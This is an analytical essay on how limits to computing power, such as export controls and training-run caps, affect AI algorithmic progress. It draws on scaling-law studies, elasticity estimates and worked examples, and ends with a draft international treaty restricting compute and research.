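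Barnett classes seven of the 36 methods on his list as academic and the other 29 as industrial. Six of the seven academic methods used fewer than 10²¹ operations, compared with 12 of the 29 industrial ones.

Only two of the academic methods date from after 2022. Context parallelism, which divides a long text among many chips, used hardware equal to about 400 H100s. The other, which finishes training on especially good data, used 1.25 × 10²³ operations. University researchers can still invent methods for large models, but these two required far more compute than most academics have.

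Small groups can also fall behind when each experiment takes little compute, because someone with more chips can try many more ideas. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes an attempt to improve the optimizer in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The company's AI agents made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. A group with eight H200s would have needed about 73 days for the same search.

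### Why small groups work on efficiency

Small groups may work on efficiency because a shortage of compute makes them better at noticing waste, or because it is one of the few kinds of AI research they can do with little compute. The reason matters for predicting what would happen if a large lab lost most of its chips. In the first case, the lab might find savings it would otherwise have missed. In the second, efficiency would take up more of the lab's research mainly because other projects had become impossible.

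The inventors don't give their own lack of chips as a reason for their work. Dao and colleagues explain that chips' arithmetic speed had grown faster than their speed at moving data, which slows down every lab that trains transformers. Jordan and colleagues point to the billions of dollars that companies spend on training. Moonshot's researchers cite the high cost of training large models in general. This is weak evidence, since researchers seldom discuss their own budgets in papers.

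Barnett's categories allow a rough check. If a shortage of compute strongly directed researchers towards efficiency, efficiency methods should make up a larger share of academic methods than of industrial ones. Two of his categories, methods that reduce the compute needed for each training step and methods for training across many chips, together account for three of the seven academic methods (43%) and 13 of the 29 industrial ones (45%). The numbers are small, and some methods in other categories also save compute. Barnett also included only methods that Meta or DeepSeek went on to use, so the list is a poor guide to university research as a whole. Still, it shows no sign that academics concentrated on efficiency more than companies did.

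Researchers with many chips have also invented methods for people who have few. ZeRO-Offload, which Barnett classes as industrial, moves part of the training work to a server's CPU and memory, so that people can train larger models on fewer GPUs. Its inventors tested it on hardware equal to about 16 H100s.

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the level of error that the model must reach and rewards whoever gets there fastest, so everyone who enters works on efficiency. A lack of chips is a good reason to use such a small model, but it doesn't explain why people with plenty of compute also take part. Prime Intellect, for example, entered with chips that would otherwise have been idle.

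## Does the value of a new algorithm depend on how much compute its user has?

The same method can be worth more to one lab than to another, depending on how much compute each has. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as Moonshot trained larger models, while other methods help more at larger scale. If a method's gain f(C) is the same for any amount of compute C, a lab that loses most of its chips still gets the same proportional benefit, but if f rises with C, the lab loses some of that benefit too.

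### A worked example

A language model's loss, its error in predicting text, usually falls along a power law as training compute grows, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A new method that shifts the line sideways reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale. A method that makes the line steeper gives a larger gain to labs with more compute.

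Suppose two methods have the same error at 10¹⁵ operations. The old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.06) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−0.08). To match the old method with compute C, the new one needs compute K, where

(K/10¹⁵)^0.08 = (C/10¹⁵)^0.06

This gives K/10¹⁵ = (C/10¹⁵)^0.75, so the gain is

f(C) = C/K = (C/10¹⁵)^0.25

| Compute with the old method | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
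|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 0.32 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| 10²³ | 10²¹ | 100 |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10¹³ operations would probably abandon it, because it needs three times as much compute as the old one at that size.

Now suppose a lab trains a model with the new method on 10²¹ operations, and export controls then cut its compute to a third. Before the cut, its model was as good as one trained with the old method on 10²³ operations, a gain of 100. After the cut, the gain is 69, and the model is as good as an old-method model trained on 2.3 × 10²² operations. Losing two thirds of its compute has therefore reduced the lab's equivalent old-method compute by more than three quarters.

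If a rival with three times as much compute also uses the new method, the same difference in compute has a larger effect on error, because the new method's line is steeper. Cutting compute to a third raises the error by 7% with the old method and by 9% with the new one.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his co-authors at MIT tested whether real methods behave like this. They started with ablations, experiments that replace one modern part of a model with an older one. They measured how much compute each version of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer needed to reach the same loss.

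Most of the gains were small. SwiGLU, a newer version of a function inside each layer, gave a gain of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a way of marking each token's position, gave 1.44, and the AdamW optimizer gave 1.67 over a simpler one. The largest, 1.87, came from changing where the model rescales its internal numbers to keep them stable.

These gains also overlapped. If the individual gains from four changes made to the transformer since 2017 had multiplied, the combined gain would have been a factor of 3.55, but it was only 1.33. The MIT researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Testing changes one at a time can therefore make each seem more important than it was.

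They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million.

The team estimated that no model can get its loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, and subtracted that amount from every loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The fitted exponents were −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the transformer, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, by the same algebra as in the worked example.

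The improvements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed the slope. The exponent was −0.089 with four of them removed. Small improvements like these should help a lab with few chips and a lab with many by about the same proportion.

### How to divide compute between model size and data

The second scale-dependent change the MIT team identified was in how labs divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. Under their rule, a lab with ten times the compute would train a model with 5.4 times as many parameters on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow at about the same rate, so the same lab would increase each roughly threefold.

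According to the team's formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ operations, but the gain is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. A university group training small models could have followed the wrong rule for years without losing much.

Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in his experiments. Even a lab with plenty of compute had drawn the wrong conclusion from small tests, and correcting it took experiments that would take about a year to run on eight H100s.

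### How much of past progress depended on scale?

The MIT team estimated how much these changes helped large labs by extending its fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the figure it used for a notable model's training compute in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
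| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply, so a fourfold gain counts as two doublings. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

The team compared its total with an earlier estimate of progress between 2012 and 2023. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu et al., 2024) analysed hundreds of models and estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold, 6.5 times the 3,360-fold gain in the team's reconstruction. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many smaller inventions could explain the difference.

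The 22,000 figure could also be too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the people who made the estimate, gives the estimate's central rate as threefold a year, with a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. At 1.5-fold a year, progress over 11 years would be less than 100-fold.

The estimate also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that better-funded labs may have had better methods, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress about tenfold. The total would then be about 2,200, which is below the reconstruction's figure.

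For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the MIT team estimates that algorithms improved about 20-fold over the period. It estimates that hardware improved 32-fold over ten years. At the smallest scales, better chips may therefore have contributed more than better algorithms.

If much of the industry's measured progress came from using the same few methods at larger scales, a lab whose limited compute stops its training runs from growing will fall behind the trend even if its researchers are as inventive as before. Falling behind therefore would not show that scarcity had made them less inventive.

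### How far can small experiments predict large ones?

The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. Epoch AI describes the result as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Even the 29-fold gain appears to need some extrapolation. The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ operations to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, but the fitted line suggests an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ to reach the harder threshold.

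A small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated gain at 10²² operations. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes, but the MIT team found very little work on doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper and reduce the transformer's advantage.

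Whether progress appears at all can also depend on the baseline. The team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary dense transformer stays at a factor of 2, because the team assumed that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale.

American and Chinese labs both already use transformers, so the 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers doesn't give American labs an advantage. The experiments are relevant to export controls because future methods might depend on scale in the same way.

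### Methods that work in small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into two classes. Compute-independent methods give similar gains with a little compute or a lot, while compute-dependent methods help large models a great deal but do little for small ones or even harm them.

The experiments tested several methods in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

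| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

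The 3.5-fold combined gain is available to a lab with few chips because it doesn't require a large cluster. FlashAttention also made training 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, but this speedup doesn't appear in the table, which counts training steps rather than time. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but can't stop all of it.

But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the gain from these methods depended on compute in this test. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the gain would level off or disappear in larger models.

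The results for the compute-dependent methods are also doubtful. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, a method that beats the baseline's loss in the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention.

For large models, Sanderson and colleagues used published comparisons to estimate the gain from each method. They estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture of experts, but only about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. If these estimates are right, the methods with the largest gains depend on a lot of compute. However, the 11-fold estimate for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differed in many other ways.

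### The case of mixture of experts

Chinese labs with limited chips, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Moonshot, favour mixture of experts. Sanderson and colleagues class the method as compute-dependent because its largest benefits appear in models trained with more than 10²³ operations. In small models, choosing experts for each token adds overhead, and the experts may not have enough capacity to specialise. Sanderson and colleagues did not test the method themselves, but others have.

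In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the efficiency gain of sparse models over dense ones grew with training compute. They predicted that a well-designed sparse model would have a gain of more than 7 at 10²² operations. They tested this by training a sparse model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The sparse model performed slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This supports their prediction at one scale, but a single pair of models can't show that the gain keeps growing.

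Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated a much larger gain, 20-fold at 10²⁰ operations and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. Earlier studies had found that the advantage shrank in larger models. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to those studies' use of a fixed training length and expert size. They trained models with up to 3.7 billion parameters, so their figure for 10²⁵ operations is also an extrapolation.

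Other work suggests that the gain is smaller or depends less on scale. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ operations, a gain of only about 1.7-fold. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), finds that under some conditions adding experts mainly shifts the line without making it steeper.

Even a scale-dependent method may lose little of its value when a lab loses chips. If Krajewski and colleagues are right, the gain roughly doubles as compute grows 100,000-fold, so a lab whose compute falls to a third would lose only about 6% of the gain. But on the MIT team's fitted lines, the same lab would lose about 35% of the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

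DeepSeek had fewer chips than American labs, but it still had a lot of compute. V3's main training run used 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 37 times the level at which Sanderson and colleagues expect the largest benefits from mixture of experts. They also class sparse attention, which DeepSeek adopted later, as compute-dependent. DeepSeek's record is therefore weak evidence of what a lab with a hundredth of its compute could achieve with the same methods.

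### What remains open to a restricted lab

Better training data can help even a lab with very little compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with different combinations of them. Training each model took at most 10¹⁹ operations, which eight H100s can do in about an hour. At the largest size, newer data gave a gain of 12 over the six years, and newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

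Measured together, data and recipes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period, much less than the 44-fold gain suggested by multiplying their separate gains. This is still a large improvement for someone whose compute never grew, and it came entirely from published work.

Some gains may even favour smaller labs. A small model has little room for useless text, so careful filtering helps it a lot. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, one study of data filtering found that the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is better not to filter. Patel and Han likewise think their data gains might matter less in large models.

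A lab with restricted compute can still use a scale-dependent method, but it gains less and may not recognise that the method is good. A true gain of 1.2 in a small test is easy to mistake for luck or the effect of a poorly tuned baseline. With more compute, the same method might give a gain of 10, which is hard to miss. Forethought argues that extra compute can therefore partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

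Small tests can also make bad ideas look good. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab that can't run the larger test may use its scarce training compute on a method that doesn't work.

Training models to reason may be another method that small labs would have missed. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. If the model is too weak to solve any of the problems, there is nothing to reinforce. Forethought thinks this probably makes the method scale-dependent, but considers the evidence inconclusive. A lab with little compute can avoid part of the problem by starting from a capable model that someone else has published.

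Researchers can sometimes detect scale dependence with little compute by testing a method at several sizes. In the worked example, tests at 10¹³, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations would give gains of 0.32, 0.56 and 1, which would show that the new method was improving faster with scale than the old one, even though it had not yet overtaken it. The MIT team found the difference between the LSTM and the transformer this way with eight old chips. But Kaplan's group also extrapolated from small models, and its rule was wrong for large ones.

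How much a lab loses from a compute restriction therefore depends on how much compute it still has. A Chinese lab limited to about 750 H100s in an overseas data centre could still use mixture of experts at a scale where the method is known to work, and test new ideas in models far larger than the MIT team's. A university group limited to 10¹⁹ operations per model could use better data and many small improvements, but it would gain almost nothing from the Chinchilla rule and would have little reason to suspect that the rule mattered.

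## Does losing compute slow discovery more than redirected effort speeds it up?

A lab that loses chips has more reason to look for efficient methods but less compute to test them. Researchers usually have to try an idea to learn whether it works, and most ideas fail. The effect on discovery depends on how well researchers' extra work can replace the missing experiments.

Barnett found that about half of the methods behind two leading open models took little compute to develop. But small tests can make bad ideas look good, so labs also have to run some larger tests.

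Suppose a lab screens 1,000 ideas, using a ten-thousandth of the compute of its flagship training run on each. It then tests the best 100 at a hundredth of the flagship's compute each, and the best ten at a fifth each. In total, the three stages take 0.1, 1 and 2 times the flagship's compute. If the lab loses 90% of this compute, it can still screen every idea, but then it has enough left for only one large test. Its researchers would have to choose the idea for that test mostly from the screening results.

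### How much of a lab's compute goes to experiments?

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported spending was $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. The research figure spread the cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion for research and development, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

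It then estimated that the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year cost roughly $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion, about two thirds of all the company's spending on compute, paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. Epoch AI's assumption about the research figure matters less, because final runs would still have made up just 12% of the research and development total if OpenAI had spent only $1 billion on research compute.

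Newer figures are less detailed. Downing estimates from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that at least 66% of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its Claude models, up from at least 51% a year earlier. The filing doesn't separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but no comparable breakdown of that spending exists.

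These shares show that labs consider experiments worth paying for. But if a lab had to run fewer, its researchers might choose them more carefully, so the shares don't measure how much progress it would lose.

### Two estimates of the same elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers' work can replace research compute. This is the elasticity of substitution from section two, which is above 1 if the two are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI systems that did AI research, but a lab short of chips faces the same problem.

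They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two inputs are good substitutes, labs should have responded by using much more compute per person. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. The constant can differ between companies, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time.

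Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Their standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.3, and their larger standard errors, from a simulation, imply 1.3 to 3.9. Because the data come from only four companies, even the wider interval may be too narrow.

Their other model allows for the growth of the largest training runs. It assumes that researchers learn from experiments at or near the size of the lab's flagship model, so a lab with a bigger flagship needs bigger experiments. The number of these "near-frontier" experiments is

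E = x × K/T

where T is the compute for training the flagship. The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If they can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

In this frontier-experiments model, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, with an interval of about −0.45 to 0.24. The simulation gave a wider interval, −0.92 to 0.72. The theory rules out a negative elasticity, so the natural reading is zero. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more near-frontier experiments.

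The predicted drop in research output when a lab loses chips depends heavily on the choice of model. Suppose, as in section two, that researchers and experiments initially contribute equally, and the lab loses 90% of its experiments. Research output falls to 46% of its initial level if the elasticity is 2.58 and to 10% if it is zero.

### Why the two models disagree

The same spending can look like substitution in one model and complementarity in the other. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a lab responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. Its spending on compute then triples relative to its spending on wages. An input's share of spending can rise after its price falls only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, and here it is ln 6 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.6.

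Now suppose the lab's flagship training run grew tenfold over the same period. A test at a tenth of the flagship's size then uses ten times as much compute as before, so even with compute at half price, it costs five times as much. The lab still spends three times as much on compute per researcher, so each researcher can run only 60% as many tests. This time, compute's share of spending rose because the tests became more expensive. That implies an elasticity below 1, and the same calculation gives about 0.3.

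The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments must grow with the flagship model. Individual methods suggest that some do and some don't. Engineers could check FlashAttention on a few chips, but Muon needed Moonshot's much larger test. The elasticity probably differs between kinds of research, and a single estimate for a whole lab averages over those differences.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't answer this question, mainly because they had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of the estimated compute used to train each company's models, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, because the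 equation uses only changes over time, but a ratio that changed over the decade would affect both estimates.

Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute affects the frontier-experiments model most. The ratio K/T then never changes, so the data contain no variation in the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for this model "could be badly wrong" as a result.

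They also argue that if the simpler model were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed its estimate. But they calculated research compute by dividing training compute by three, so the added variable is part of the outcome the equation is meant to explain. Adding it could therefore change the estimate even if the simpler model were correct.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

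| Version | Elasticity, simpler model | Elasticity, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the simpler model's estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. The lower estimate slightly favors complements, although its interval includes 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out complements. The case for strong substitution is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

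Later work has not resolved the question. Tadepalli's model of AI research uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but this figure describes how well AI systems can replace human researchers. He took the values from existing models of AI-driven growth, and his model leaves out experimental compute.

### Bottlenecks when AI systems do some of the research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu both co-authored the paper. Its model separates compute for experiments from compute for running AI research assistants, and either can become a bottleneck.

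At labs that use AI systems for coding, research effort now depends partly on compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI systems for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When a lab that uses AI this way loses chips, it also loses some of its research effort, so it has less effort to redirect.

AI systems may also run out of easy improvements as they put in more effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of the small NanoGPT model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human work declined much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run.

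Redirected effort can also yield only limited gains if it improves just one part of training. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half of the compute, and researchers can improve only one of them without large experiments. If they make that process ten times as efficient, the compute needed for training falls to 55% of its earlier level, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Eliminating the process altogether would only double efficiency.

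Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each new generation of AI models would have to help with research for algorithmic progress to accelerate without more chips or staff. Each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since early 2025. They get this by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported from using Claude over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but also that the effect of each point has been growing. On these figures, a lab with fixed compute can still improve its algorithms, but it can't yet rely on AI to keep its progress accelerating.

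They also suggest one way a lasting shortage could redirect research. They start from Gundlach and colleagues' finding that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs most. In the usual model, a system's capability is A × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute, so better algorithms can replace compute without limit. In an extreme alternative, capability is T times the smaller of A and T. A lab with T = 100 can then double its capability from 5,000 to 10,000 by raising A from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 200 adds nothing.

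Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute kept growing. A lab has no incentive to develop methods that need more compute than it expects to have, and it could not test them anyway. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs. This applies the direction claim to scale, and if it is right, past progress is a poor guide to what a restricted lab could do. But it is a conjecture, and the lab would still need enough experimental compute to find those methods.

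Labs could measure the trade-off directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and experimental compute, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. A simpler option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either input alone helped little and doubling both helped a lot, the two would be complements.

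### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows what redirected effort has to achieve. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a lab's algorithmic progress is proportional to

(efficiency effort)^0.6 × (experimental compute)^0.3

Efficiency effort is the time researchers put into saving compute. Both exponents are below 1 because doubling either input less than doubles the number of discoveries.

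If the lab loses nine tenths of its experimental compute and changes nothing else, its progress falls to 0.1^0.3, or 50%, of the earlier rate. Restoring that rate takes 10^(0.3/0.6), or about 3.2, times as much efficiency effort. A lab that devoted 10% of its researchers' time to efficiency can do this by raising the share to 32%. If efficiency already took more than about 32% of their time, the lab can't make up the loss even by assigning everyone to it.

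The result depends on the ratio of the two exponents, which can be estimated from research spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, an input's share of research spending equals its exponent, the percentage by which research output rises when the lab uses 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for most of the rest, the exponents should be closer to 0.3 for effort and 0.6 for compute.

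| Exponent on effort | Exponent on compute | Progress after a tenfold loss, same effort | Rise in effort needed | Highest starting share that can break even, tenfold loss | Highest starting share that can break even, threefold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 71% | 1.8 times | 56% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 3.2 times | 32% | 58% |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 35% | 10 times | 10% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 25% | 100 times | 1% | 11% |

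If effort has the larger exponent, a lab could make up for a threefold loss of compute by redirecting its researchers to efficiency work, provided they previously spent less than 58% of their time on it. If compute has the larger exponent, that threshold falls to 11%.

Nobody publishes the share of research effort that labs spend on efficiency. As a rough guide, efficiency methods made up about 45% of the industrial methods on Barnett's list, though this is a share of successful methods, not of researchers' time. If the share of effort is also close to 45%, a lab can increase its efficiency effort by a factor of at most 2.2. With exponents of 0.6 on effort and 0.3 on compute, that would make up for a threefold loss of compute but not a tenfold one. After a tenfold loss, even a lab that did only efficiency research would make just 81% as much progress as before.

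The calculation so far assumes that a lab moves people to efficiency research but not chips. A lab can also give efficiency a larger share of its remaining experiments, as the lab in section one's example did. If both shares rise together, they need to rise only 2.2-fold to break even after a tenfold loss of compute, and the highest starting share that can break even rises from 32% to 46%. But the lab gives up research on everything else, including new capabilities and better products.

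### What if the elasticity isn't 1?

The formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between effort and compute is exactly 1, which means that enough extra effort can make up for any loss of compute short of a total loss. The next table varies this elasticity but keeps the same exponents for small changes. The lab again loses nine tenths of its experimental compute.

| Elasticity | Progress with the same effort | Rise in effort needed to break even | Progress with unlimited effort |
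|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 65% | 1.7 times | No upper limit |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times | No upper limit |
| 0.5 | 29% | Impossible | 34% |
| 0 | 13% | Impossible | 13% |

At Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of the elasticity, a lab could make up the loss by raising the share of its research devoted to efficiency from 30% to 51%. If the elasticity is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could restore progress to only 34% of its earlier rate, and if it is zero, extra researchers add nothing.

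The lab-rate claim, that a restricted lab makes more algorithmic progress than it would have made with more chips, therefore holds only if the lab had been putting little of its effort into efficiency, the loss of compute is moderate, and researchers can substitute for experiments fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, the claim fails for any lab that was already short of experiments, even one that had neglected efficiency completely.

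### Three ways to restrict compute

A cap on the size of a single training run takes away the least experimental compute. OpenAI's final runs used about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. If a cap had stopped those runs, OpenAI could have used that compute to run 11% more experiments. By the formula above, this would have increased progress by about 3%. The cap would also have given OpenAI a strong reason to look for better algorithms, since it could no longer improve its models by training larger ones.

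In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, the benefit would be much larger. If a cap cuts the largest permitted run to a tenth of its size, an experiment near that size also needs a tenth of the compute, so the lab can run ten times as many. A cap on run size is the restriction most likely to speed up discovery. But the lab would discover methods for models below the cap, and it could lose much of the gain from methods that work best at large scale. If smaller models earned less money, the lab might also cut its research budget.

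A cap on all of a lab's hardware also reduces experiments, and it can cut research compute by a larger proportion than total compute. Suppose OpenAI had lost two thirds of its compute in 2024 but had continued to serve all its users. Its compute would have fallen from $6.8 billion to about $2.3 billion. Serving users would have taken $1.8 billion of that, leaving less than $0.5 billion for research and development, about a tenth of the original amount. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 give almost the same result, even if it stopped offering free access to Claude. In practice, a lab would probably raise prices or turn some users away, but then it would earn less money for research.

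In the frontier-experiments model, losing compute need not slow discovery if a lab shrinks its flagship in proportion to its research compute, because it can then run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Shrinking the flagship is easier when every lab faces the same cap. A lab whose rivals are still growing has to test methods for larger models to keep up, so each experiment uses a larger share of its remaining compute.

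Controls on one country have this second effect, but that country's labs can still learn from everyone else. Suppose Chinese labs produce a fifth of the world's algorithmic progress, other labs produce the rest, and everyone publishes. If controls halve the Chinese labs' progress, global progress falls by 10%. The progress available to Chinese labs also falls by only 10%, because they can use the methods other labs publish. If the other labs publish nothing, it falls by half. The restricted labs could therefore lag only slightly behind the leaders even while discovering much less themselves.

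The world-rate claim would hold in this example only if the Chinese labs discovered more than before despite running fewer experiments, or if their methods helped other labs discover more. Early reports from China after the November rule on overseas data centres describe delays to new models.

If followers can skip experiments by learning from the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's. But much of MiniMax's share comes from one family of video models, and without it the share could be as low as 12.2%. Z.ai's share is also close to OpenAI's. The evidence that followers save on experiments is therefore weak, and a chip shortage may slow their research as much as it slows a leader's.

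### Why some proposals restrict research as well as chips

Some people want to slow AI progress everywhere, and they see efficient algorithms as a way around limits on compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict both compute and research. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues on the paper, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until that can be done safely.

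The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

These limits would still allow a lot of research. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete an unmonitored run of almost 10²² operations in less than three weeks. Half of the methods on Barnett's list used less than a tenth of that. Better algorithms and data would also make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable systems. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that contributes to the most advanced AI. They would also prohibit research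 that undermines enforcement, such as methods for training a model across scattered chips (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

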